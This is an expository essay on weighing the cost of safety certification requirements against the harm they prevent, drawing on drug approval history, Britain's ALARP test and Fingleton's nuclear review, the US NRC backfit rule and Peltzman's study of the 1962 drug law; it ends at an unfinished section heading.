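# Proportionality in safety approval: which certification requirements are worth their cost

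## What safety approval does and what it costs

Under approval regulation, the maker of a dangerous product must test it, and a regulator or licensed assessor must accept the results, before anyone may sell or use it. Medicines, airliners, nuclear reactors and many medical devices reach the market this way. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration on aircraft. Certification is the formal finding that a product, firm or process meets the requirements.

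Some of those requirements prevent a great deal of harm, but others cost a lot and prevent little. Proportionality is the principle that the safety a requirement adds should justify its cost. Applying it requires knowing what approval achieves that weaker rules do not, and who pays for it.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval regulation as the power to make a firm run tests combined with the power to use the results to forbid what the firm wants to do next. The tests keep a veto from being guesswork, and the veto lets the regulator stop a firm that runs the tests badly from selling anyway.

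Several related kinds of rule lack one or both of these powers. Registration requires a maker to tell the authorities that a product exists but gives them no say over test results. Disclosure requires the maker to report or publish results. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, developers of the largest models had to report certain safety tests, for example, but no official could stop a release because of them. Under self-certification, the maker tests the product against a published standard and declares that it conforms. Liability applies when an injured person sues, though the prospect of paying damages should encourage makers to be more careful beforehand. Countries that require approval usually keep these other rules as well.

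The American system for approving drugs came out of a poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent out 633 shipments. A few simple animal tests would have exposed the poison, but nobody tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, puts the dead at 71 adults and 34 children. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining stock and, with help from local officials and doctors, recovered all but about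 six of the 240 gallons. They could legally seize it because it was labeled an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Ballentine writes that the agency would have had no case if Massengill had called it a "solution".

A bill to replace the old drug law had been in Congress for five years by then, according to the FDA's own history of the period, *Part II*. It passed after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938. The law required makers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models roughly as the United States approves aircraft, notes that the agency at first had only 60 days to refuse a drug and no power to check whether it worked. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and added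 trials of effectiveness.

### What approval adds

Safety approval blocks harmful products when the regulator rejects them, but much of its effect comes from products that firms never submit. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models this mathematically. A product has an unknown quality, *x*. The firm initially knows slightly more about *x* than the regulator does, and it can pay for experiments whose results both of them see. If the regulator approves the product, the firm gains *x* and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* represents the regulator's extra caution. The firm would therefore want to sell some products that the regulator would prefer to keep off the market. In the model, firms with good private information and good early results tend to apply soonest. Firms with weaker products either pay for more experiments, hoping to improve the record,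 or give up. The regulator therefore deters the worst products without having to judge them. It is less effective with products just below its standard, because it often cannot distinguish them from those just above.

The same gap between firm and regulator produces extra testing, because a firm that needs approval has to keep testing until the regulator is satisfied, not just its own managers. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it will soon submit another application and has reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

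Tests also produce knowledge. Doctors can read about a drug's doses and side effects on its label partly because the required trials measured them. Patients who cannot tell a safe drug from a dangerous one have some reason to avoid both, and Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, argue that approval can raise consumers' confidence in a product.

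Experience with medicines suggests that a regulator may not get the same tests by asking for them after a product goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of the follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. A firm that is already selling its drug has little to gain from finishing a study that may bring bad news.

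### What it costs

Carpenter and Ezell locate the main cost of approval in the experiments that come before the decision, not in the slow officials people tend to complain about. The figures for medicines support them. The FDA's fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 for fiscal 2027, according to its fee table, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. That is less than 3 percent of the mean cost of developing one new drug between 2000 and 2018, which Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) put at $172.7 million in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*. An older breakdown, reproduced in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, assigns 63 percent of the cost to clinical trials and 5 percent to everything between submission and launch.

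Regulation accounts for only part of the cost of that testing, because a company would run some trials anyway to learn whether its drug works and to persuade doctors to prescribe it. A requirement adds only the cost of the testing that the firm would have skipped without it, and nobody observes that cost directly.

Delay costs money even when the laboratory bill stays the same. Sertkaya and colleagues' figure rises to $515.8 million when it includes drugs that fail, and to $879.3 million when it also includes the cost of capital tied up for years before any sales. The cost of capital is about two fifths of that last total, though here too much of the waiting would happen under any rules. Delay also shortens the period of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a patent's term runs from the day of filing, so each extra month of assessment after that takes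 a month from protected sales. European law lets makers of medicines recover some of the lost time, but not makers of devices. Delay also harms users, since a patient who needs the product this year gets nothing from its approval three years later.

Some useful products never appear because of the cost of safety tests. For example, a device might earn its maker $30 million if approved, but need $20 million worth of tests that it has a 60 percent chance of passing. The expected return is $18 million, less than the tests cost, so the maker drops the project. A count of refusals would not include this loss, because no regulator refused the device.

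All this affects small firms most, because a test costs the same whatever the firm's size. A $10 million trial costs $10 per unit for a company that sells a million units, and $1,000 per unit for one that sells ten thousand. Learning how to apply is also a fixed cost. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software as a Medical Device* lists lack of regulatory knowledge as a barrier to entry, especially for start-ups. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of medical device for which American regulators had eased the requirements, and concluded that the change helped small firms and firms with little regulatory experience.

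### False approval and false rejection

An approval regime can err by letting through a harmful product (a false approval, which much of the literature calls a Type I error) or by blocking or delaying a product whose benefits exceed its harms (a false rejection, or Type II error). Carpenter and Ting's example of a false approval is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Their example of a false rejection is the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, in the United States. Critics have blamed that delay for thousands of deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted the calculation.

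Approval procedures that reduce wrongful approvals commonly increase wrongful refusals, and vice versa. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 10 percent of bad products and wrongly refuses 10 percent of good ones, and the agency adds a second, independent reviewer with the same error rates. If both must approve a product, only 1 percent of bad products get through, but the agency refuses 19 percent of good ones. If one approval is enough, the agency refuses only 1 percent of good products but passes 19 percent of bad ones. Better tests can reduce both errors, so the quality of a test matters more than the number of people who sign off on it.

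In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator's errors also depend on the size of the firm. When a small firm applies after little testing, the regulator suspects that it skipped experiments it could not easily afford, and rejects more applications, including those for good products. After long testing, the regulator becomes too trusting, because it assumes that a small firm would have paid for so much testing only if its product were strong. Carpenter and Ting checked the predictions about false approvals against FDA records and found support for them.

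Regulators have a personal reason to fear approving a harmful drug more than rejecting a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an openly hostile critique of the agency, gives the classic argument. When an approved drug kills a child, reporters and congressional committees can trace the death to the officials who approved it, but the parents of a child who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never learn that the drug existed. Mistaken approvals also tend to get corrected, because injuries prompt complaints and withdrawals, while a mistaken rejection can go unnoticed for years. The critique quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to approve it after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor accepted the data but would not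 sign, telling him to "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if something went wrong.

That is one critic's anecdote, and the systematic evidence is thinner than the critic's confidence suggests. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched the literature since 1990 and found 15 empirical studies, more than half of them from two research programs. One study, covering 2010 to 2015, fits the critic's argument. In 81 percent of the cases where the FDA disagreed with its outside advisers, the advisers had favored a product and the agency did not approve it. Another study, running to 2021, found that the agency approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended. There is also evidence that reviews go faster when patient groups are wealthy and the press is paying attention.

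Rejecting a treatment can draw strong public criticism when the people hurt by the decision are easy to identify. In 2026 the FDA refused RP1, a treatment for melanoma, after a trial of 140 people in which tumors shrank or disappeared in about a third. CBS News, in *FDA blocked melanoma drug as confusion reigned under Makary*, reported anger from doctors and a hostile editorial in the *Wall Street Journal*. It also reported the case for refusing, which was that every patient had received a second drug alongside RP1, the trial had no comparison group, and the agency had warned the company about the design. The FDA's head, Marty Makary, resigned that May. Drug rejections were only one complaint against him, and Perrone and Kim (2026), in *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief*, give as much space to anger from anti-abortion groups and vaping companies.

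The RP1 dispute fits the theory better than it might seem to, because the trial had already produced patients who did well and doctors who could speak for others like them. Most false rejections have no such patients or doctors to speak up, especially when the maker gave up before any trial. An agency that responds to blame will therefore find it easier to add a requirement than to remove one.

### Judging each requirement at the margin

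A safety approval regime is a set of requirements, and it can be worth its cost overall even when some of them are not. People often end up arguing about whether to have approval at all, which is seldom the useful question for this reason. In the following example, a country approves portable gas heaters under three requirements. The figures are invented and include deaths and injuries converted into money.

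| Requirement | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for carbon monoxide | $2 million | $40 million | $38 million |
| Test that the heater shuts off if it tips over | $5 million | $8 million | $3 million |
| Second laboratory repeats both tests | $12 million | $1 million | −$11 million |
| Whole regime | $19 million | $49 million | $30 million |

This regime prevents more than twice as much harm as it costs, but most of the money goes on repeat tests that do almost nothing. Abolishing the regime would lose a net benefit of $30 million a year, while dropping only the repeat tests would raise that benefit to $41 million. A marginal assessment measures what each requirement adds when the others are already in place, and here it keeps two requirements and removes one. The animal test that Massengill did not run would rank first in any such assessment,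 but its success would not justify the requirement ranked last.

The figures in a row can depend on the other rows. The second laboratory's repeat tests prevent only $1 million of harm because the first laboratory rarely passes bad heaters. If it often did, the carbon monoxide test by itself would prevent less than $40 million of harm, and the repeat tests would prevent more than $1 million.

Marginal reasoning also applies to how much testing a single requirement should involve. If a drug causes some otherwise unknown injury in a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that a trial of *n* patients includes no case of it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes roughly 3/*p* patients, which is about 3,000 for an injury that affects one patient in 1,000 and about 30,000 for one that affects one in 10,000. The last 27,000 patients cost about nine times as much as the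 first 3,000 and reveal a harm a tenth as common. That may be worth paying for if the injury is fatal and millions of healthy people will take the drug. It almost certainly is not for a last-resort cancer treatment, since most of the people waiting for the result would die before it came.

Even with good estimates of cost and benefit, someone has to decide how far a requirement's cost may exceed its benefit before the requirement is dropped. One option is to drop it as soon as the cost exceeds the benefit. British safety law instead requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

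## How regulators weigh a requirement's cost against its safety gain

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road fell in on him. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether securing the road's roof and sides had been "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase meant less than "physically possible". A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and could omit the precaution only by showing that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

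The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same phrase, and it covers British workplaces from building sites to reactors. Regulators usually call the duty to reduce risks ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts have given little guidance on how to weigh cost against safety. Most of the method comes from documents that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, wrote for its own inspectors.

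### The ALARP test step by step

A firm starts from what its industry already does well, which HSE calls relevant good practice. HSE inspectors probably make most of their judgments by comparing a firm's precautions with this practice. In principle, someone weighed cost against risk when the practice became established, so the firm need not do so again. The firm cannot use a cost calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. It also cannot use one to justify poor engineering, a breach of a specific legal duty, or a risk so high that HSE regards it as intolerable.

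The arithmetic matters where good practice does not exist, is out of date or does not fit the plant. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the rule. A firm may refuse a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

where the benefit is the money value of the deaths, injuries and other harm that the measure would prevent. A factor of 1 would be an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, and anything higher favors safety. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

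HSE lets a firm count the costs of installation, training, maintenance and lost production, but the firm must subtract any savings the measure brings. An oil company that stops a platform to fit a safety device cannot count the oil left in the ground as lost, because it will sell that oil later. HSE does not consider whether the firm can afford the measure, because it wants one standard for rich and poor firms. The duty therefore gives no relief to small firms, even though fixed costs burden them most.

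The checklist works through the case of a chemical plant that might explode. It values the harm from one explosion in 2003 prices.

| Harm | People | Value each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £8,288,000 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £2,050,000 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £60,000 |
| All | 360 | | £37,134,000 |

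The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance over its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. Dividing £37,134,000 by 4,000 puts the benefit of removing the risk entirely at about £9,283. Because an explosion would kill many people, HSE expects a high disproportion factor, though it considers more than 10 unlikely. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor.

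That is a small sum for an accident that would kill 20 people, and it depends almost entirely on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. HSE warns that some inputs to such a calculation may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose the company refuses a measure costing £200,000, which is 21.5 times the benefit and well over the limit. If explosions were three times as likely, the ratio would fall to 7.2 and the company would have to pay for the measure. HSE would not find the refusal convincing unless the company had used a cautious figure for the risk. The company would have a stronger case for refusing a £400,000 measure, because the ratio would be above 14 even on the higher estimate.

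Discounting also favors safety. HSE lets firms discount future health benefits by no more than 1.5 percent a year but requires them to discount future costs by at least 3.5 percent. At those rates, a pound's worth of injury prevented 25 years from now counts as 69 pence today, while a pound spent then counts as 42 pence. The rates differ because people value safety more as they grow richer.

How much a firm must spend also depends on what each measure is compared with. At an existing plant, HSE compares each option with the present situation and expects the firm to take the safest one that passes. Suppose an alarm costs £100,000 and prevents £80,000 of harm, while an automatic shutdown system costs £500,000 and prevents £100,000 of harm. If a measure passes when it costs no more than 10 times its benefit, both pass, so the firm must install the shutdown system, which costs five times its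 benefit. But the system costs £400,000 more than the alarm and prevents only £20,000 more harm, a ratio of 20, so it would fail a marginal assessment, which compares it with the alarm.

For a plant still under construction, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable and weighs the others against it. If it started from an alarm instead, for example, the builder could refuse a shutdown system. New plants often end up safer than old ones even under the same duty, because building a precaution into the design costs less than adding it later, and a new plant has more years left to benefit from it.

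### What the duty became in nuclear power

In 2025 the British government asked John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, to review nuclear regulation. Fingleton (2025) concluded in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that firms and regulators applying the ALARP standard, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". He found that they kept reducing risks that were already tiny, whatever the cost.

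The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, sets nine numerical targets for risks and radiation doses. Each has an upper level that a new plant should at least meet, and a lower objective at which inspectors should stop pressing for more. According to Fingleton, the usual practice is to apply a disproportion factor of 10 at the upper level and 1 at the objective.

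Fingleton's main complaint about the targets is about the objective for public radiation exposure in normal operation. HSE regards a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. Under the standard model of radiation harm, known as linear no-threshold, even the smallest dose carries some risk, and the risk of fatal cancer rises by 5 percent per sievert. At that rate, a one-in-a-million yearly risk corresponds to a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

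Under HSE's values, avoiding such a dose justifies little spending. The checklist doubles the value of preventing a death when the cause is cancer, to about £2.7 million in 2003 prices, so removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth about £2.70 per person per year. At a factor of 1, protecting 1,000 neighbors from the full 0.02 millisieverts a year for 60 years would justify spending about £160,000 before discounting.

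Defenders of the objective reply that it is only a guide to when inspectors should stop and does not bind anyone. Fingleton answers that firms and inspectors treat it as a target anyway. He adds that the regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had not changed much. Good practice can tighten in the same way, as inspectors come to expect the newest plant's precautions at the next one even if the danger has not grown.

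Several of his examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, an established design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British assessment. Some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimeter limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which is a different kind of reactor. One alternative they raised was a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 meters long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken much time and money.

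Hitachi-GE added fine air filters to two of the reactor's exhaust systems. Fingleton calls the change expensive, without giving a price, and puts the dose reduction at one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, so on the standard model of radiation risk, the filters would reduce a person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. If 100,000 people each avoided that dose every year for 60 years, the benefit would be worth about £80,000 on HSE's 2003 values. Even if costs of up to 10 times the benefit were accepted, the justified spending would be only £800,000.

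The clearest saving came when the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for proportionate earthquake protection at a new building. This saved about £94 million and nine months.

A more famous example, the fish protection at the Hinkley Point C power station, is required by nature protection rules and the station's planning consent, not by ALARP. Protecting fish from the station's cooling system will cost £700 million. EDF, which is building the station, estimates from modeling that the equipment will save 528 twaite shad and smaller numbers of other fish each year, plus about one salmon every twelve years. Over 60 years, that comes to roughly £21,000 per fish. EDF has an obvious interest in a low estimate of the benefit, though Fingleton notes that the number of shad may be even lower. Because the nature protection and planning rules give developers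 much less room than ALARP to refuse a measure over its cost, changing the safety test would not have saved the money.

Fingleton chose these cases to support an argument and did not cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people would speak openly. But the filters would have been hard to justify even with a disproportion factor of 10, and the weapons establishment made its saving under the existing law. Fingleton found that most ALARP assessments in the industry rest on qualitative argument, and that firms add precautions because they expect that to be easier than challenging the regulator. In much of the sector, the problem seems to be that nobody does the calculation, which a lower disproportion factor would not fix.

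### Whether to replace gross disproportion

Even so, Fingleton also wants to replace the gross disproportion test with a duty to do what is proportionate (Recommendation 8). Firms, regulators and courts would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, how many people it could hurt and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. They would also consider official policy and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

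Fingleton has some legal support. Britain's highest court discussed the gross disproportion test in 2011 in *Baker v Quantum*, and the judgment called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* explains. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. Fingleton also points out that the international body for radiation protection asks for proportionate decisions, and that other countries do not use the British phrase.

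Recommendation 8 contains no number. The maximum the company might have to spend at the chemical plant would presumably fall from £93,000 toward £9,300, but nobody could say how far without knowing how a judge would weigh six considerations. An employer who finds "grossly disproportionate" vague may not find "proportionate" much clearer.

The UK government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle but was more cautious about this one. In its response of March 13, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation rather than remove the term. It planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of 2026, while keeping the existing level of protection. Ministers called the 0.02-millisievert objective overly conservative and asked for an expert panel to define terms such as "broadly acceptable" for the nuclear industry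 by June. They ruled out changes to the standard radiation model and to legal dose limits.

Progress has been slow. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on September 30 that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, with key clarifications on risk definitions more than 90 days late. ONR has moved faster on matters within its own control. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that ONR has issued guidance meant to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate. Safety cases are the documents in which a firm shows how it controls its hazards. ONR has also published a policy reminding inspectors that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice.

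HSE's guidelines give the main argument for keeping the bias toward safety. Estimates of rare accidents are imprecise, and an unexpected error kills more people where the risk is high. Demanding more protection as risk rises partly compensates for that imprecision. The argument supports a high factor better for possible disasters than for tiny routine doses, where the harm stays small even if the estimate is several times too low.

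When the bias toward safety is a factor of 10, a firm may have to spend £13 million to prevent one death, even though HSE values preventing a death at £1.3 million. The same money would prevent ten deaths if it could buy safety elsewhere at HSE's valuation.

In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the whole reform program rests on assumption, plays down safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. They have a point about the trade-offs. Ministers say that they are not deregulating, but they have kept the linear no-threshold model, under which any rise in dose brings some rise in risk. If the yearly dose objective rose from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, the risk at the objective would rise from one in a million to five in a million. That increase is a trade-off, though one can reasonably accept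 the higher risk.

Fingleton replies that delay also causes deaths, because Britain burns gas while it waits for reactors. He calculates that one Hinkley Point reactor could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, and he wants ministers to count such benefits when they decide how much nuclear risk to tolerate. That benefit depends on what would otherwise generate the electricity. Stirling and Johnstone complain that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If wind farms and storage could replace much of the gas sooner, delaying a reactor would do less harm than Fingleton supposes.

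Staff shortages could weaken any new test. Prospect, a union that represents professional staff in both the nuclear industry and its regulators, supports nuclear power and says its members will consider genuine improvements. But in its response, *Time to stop talking and start acting*, it complains that regulators cannot pay enough to attract and keep specialists. Fingleton agrees that a lack of experienced people leads to overcautious decisions. An inspector has to understand a risk well to be comfortable telling a firm that it has done enough.

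Other critics think the government has been too timid. The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* calls on ministers to scrap ALARP. The free-market think tank argues that a British regulator is blamed for accidents but faces no penalty for delay, an argument critics of the FDA also make about medicines. It reports that France and Finland built reactors of the same design as Hinkley Point C for 27 and 53 percent less. That comparison covers total project costs, including labor, financing and management, so it doesn't isolate ALARP's effect. Scrapping the duty would also remove the calculation that lets a firm refuse an extravagant precaution.

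### The American test for licensed reactors

The American rule protects reactor owners from changes in the regulator's demands. A backfit is a new or changed requirement on a plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already licensed. The definition in eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, a continuously updated online version of the rule, covers equipment, design, operating procedures and the organization needed to run the plant. A backfit can result from a new regulation or from a change in how NRC staff interpret an existing one.

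Before imposing a backfit, the NRC must ordinarily find, in a documented analysis, that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The analysis considers, where relevant, the change in accident risk to the public, workers' radiation exposure, the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, and whether the added complexity could make the plant less safe.

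Requiring a "substantial" increase in safety can exclude small improvements even when they are cheap. Suppose a change costs $50,000 and prevents $100,000 of expected harm. A British operator would have to make it, but the NRC probably could not require it of an American plant, because such a small gain would hardly count as substantial.

The NRC need not weigh a change's cost against its safety gain when a plant must make the change to comply with its license or with existing rules, or when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The same exception applies when the NRC redefines what level of protection is adequate. The agency must still explain in writing why an exception applies, though in an emergency it can act first and explain afterward. If several methods would achieve adequate protection, the owner can normally choose the cheapest.

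These exceptions took their present form because of a lawsuit. The NRC adopted an earlier version of the rule in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged it. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Atomic Energy Act obliges the NRC to ensure adequate protection, and that the agency may not consider cost when deciding what this requires. The Act also allows the NRC to demand safety beyond the adequate level, and the court held that the agency may weigh cost when it does so. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it did not distinguish the two cases clearly enough. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988.

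The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, objecting that the NRC had never defined adequate protection. It argued that if the agency could set the level case by case, it might quietly let cost influence its decisions. The court upheld the new rule in 1989 and allowed the NRC to judge adequacy case by case, so adequate protection, the most important boundary in the American system, has no numerical definition.

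During the Fukushima disaster of 2011, operators struggled to release steam and gas from the structures around their overheating reactors. In June 2013 the NRC ordered American plants with similar structures to install vents that would keep working after a reactor core had melted. It justified the order as a substantial improvement worth its cost. The dollar value of the expected harm prevented was less than the cost, and NRC staff relied partly on benefits they could not price, such as another layer of defense if earlier ones failed.

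The staff had also proposed filters on the vents to trap radioactive particles. Further analysis showed that nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer was already far below the NRC's safety goal. The filters therefore could not substantially increase protection, and the commissioners dropped the idea in August 2015.

Owners can also challenge the use of an exception. In 2015 NRC staff told the power company Exelon that safety valves at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois did not comply with existing rules, although the staff had earlier accepted the arrangement. Exelon appealed, and in 2016 the agency's senior staff official ruled that the staff had changed their interpretation and so could not use the compliance exception to avoid the cost test.

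As of July 17, 2026, the backfit rule had last been amended in July 2024. A broader revision may have changed it since. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due in November 2026, and to set stringent thresholds for requiring design changes after reactor construction has begun.

### How the tests differ

The British test puts the burden of proof on the firm, which must show that the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate. Under the American rule, the regulator must show that a backfit is worth its cost. This difference matters most when nobody can estimate a precaution's benefit with any confidence. A British firm will then struggle to justify leaving the precaution out, while the NRC will struggle to justify imposing it unless it can invoke adequate protection.

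British law and the NRC also differ on how much a measure may cost relative to its benefit. Suppose a change to an existing reactor costs $50 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. British law would require the change if it allowed costs of up to 10 times the benefit. The NRC would have difficulty justifying the cost, though its decision on the Fukushima vents shows that it does not always require measured benefits to at least equal costs.

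Both countries set a minimum level of safety that applies regardless of cost. In the United States, this minimum is called adequate protection. In Britain, it consists of legal limits, such as radiation doses of 1 millisievert a year for the public and 20 for workers, together with HSE's view that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit. The British limits are easier to check because they are numerical, but the American minimum is easier to raise after an accident because the NRC can redefine what is adequate without a cost analysis.

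Neither method works well for rare disasters, because both multiply a very small probability by a very large harm, and a modest error in either number can reverse the answer. HSE responds by raising the disproportion factor when many people could die at once, reasoning that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each, though no court has confirmed that view.

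American calculations can go wrong by leaving out harm. In 2014 the NRC's commissioners decided not to make plants move older spent fuel out of crowded cooling pools sooner, after staff found the safety gain too small. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and two Princeton physicists objected in the journal *Science* in 2017 that the analysis had excluded terrorist attacks and any damage more than 50 miles from the plant. If they are right, the proposal failed partly because the NRC counted only some of the harm it might prevent. A disproportion factor would have offset part of that error, although it isn't designed to correct for omitted harm.

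European Union law has a third test, which uses no numbers and applies to rules as well as individual decisions. The Court of Justice set it out in *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. A requirement must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim, and necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve it as well. Its burdens must also not be disproportionate to the aim. The second laboratory that repeats every gas heater test is suitable because it catches a few errors, but it would be unnecessary if occasional audits of the first laboratory caught as many for less money. The court upheld the hormone ban, however. It gives legislators wide discretion and intervenes only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

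## What medicines show about approving too much and too little

All of these tests depend on someone estimating what a requirement prevents and what it costs. Economists and statisticians have worked on both estimates for medicines since the early 1970s, looking for bad drugs that regulators approved and good drugs that patients never got. The best-known early study concluded that Congress had made American drug law far too strict.

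### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

The 1962 drug amendments required trials of effectiveness and let the FDA control how companies tested new drugs on people. Senator Estes Kefauver, whose hearings led to the law, thought companies were using exaggerated claims to sell doctors expensive drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had saved more by not buying useless drugs than they had lost by going without useful ones.

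Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs the 1962 amendments had kept off the market. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Some of that fall might have happened without the amendments, so he used data from 1948 to 1962 to forecast introductions from prescription sales, spending on doctors' services and the number of drugs already introduced. The forecast for the years after 1962 was about 41 new drugs a year. Actual introductions fell short of it by 25 a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

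He then put a value on the missing drugs. Economists measure a product's value to its buyers as the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they did pay. By this measure, each year's new drugs were worth $51.9 million a year to patients before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. The $42 million difference would recur every year the drugs stayed in use. At a discount rate of 10 percent, losing that amount every year forever is equivalent to losing $420 million at once, and each year under the law added another such loss.

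Peltzman weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they should have learned from experience and prescribed the drugs less. He compared sales one year and four years after launch. Drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 averaged 8.3 percent of their markets at both points, although their prices fell slightly relative to older drugs. He concluded that the waste had been tiny, about $0.4 million for a year's new drugs in their first year on the market. He estimated the law's net loss at $330 million to $400 million a year, which he compared to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

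Where Peltzman had a choice of assumptions, he tried to favor the law. For example, he assumed that patients wasted no money on drugs approved after 1962. He also checked his results against the judgments of hospitals, state purchasing panels and the American Medical Association's drug council, and did not change his conclusion.

The forecast is open to criticism because it rests on 15 yearly observations and cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes at about the same time. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors everywhere, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. Peltzman responded by comparing the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971. Economists who later studied the two countries in more detail found that drug research had become less productive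 in Britain too, though by less. The amendments probably explain a large part of the American fall, but not all of it.

Peltzman's estimate of waste is much weaker. It assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, yet many patients get better without treatment, and a doctor who has given them a useless drug will tend to credit the drug. Steady sales may only mean that nobody noticed the drug was useless. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and many of them had been on sale for decades. Those products included many combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out of his calculation. A count of products also does not show how much patients spent on them. Even so, the FDA's findings are hard to reconcile with an estimate of only $0.4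 million in waste.

The article also leaves out drug safety. Had the stricter testing prevented even one disaster on the scale of thalidomide in Europe, the balance could look quite different. (The FDA kept thalidomide itself off the American market under the old law.)

### Choosing the false-positive limit for each disease

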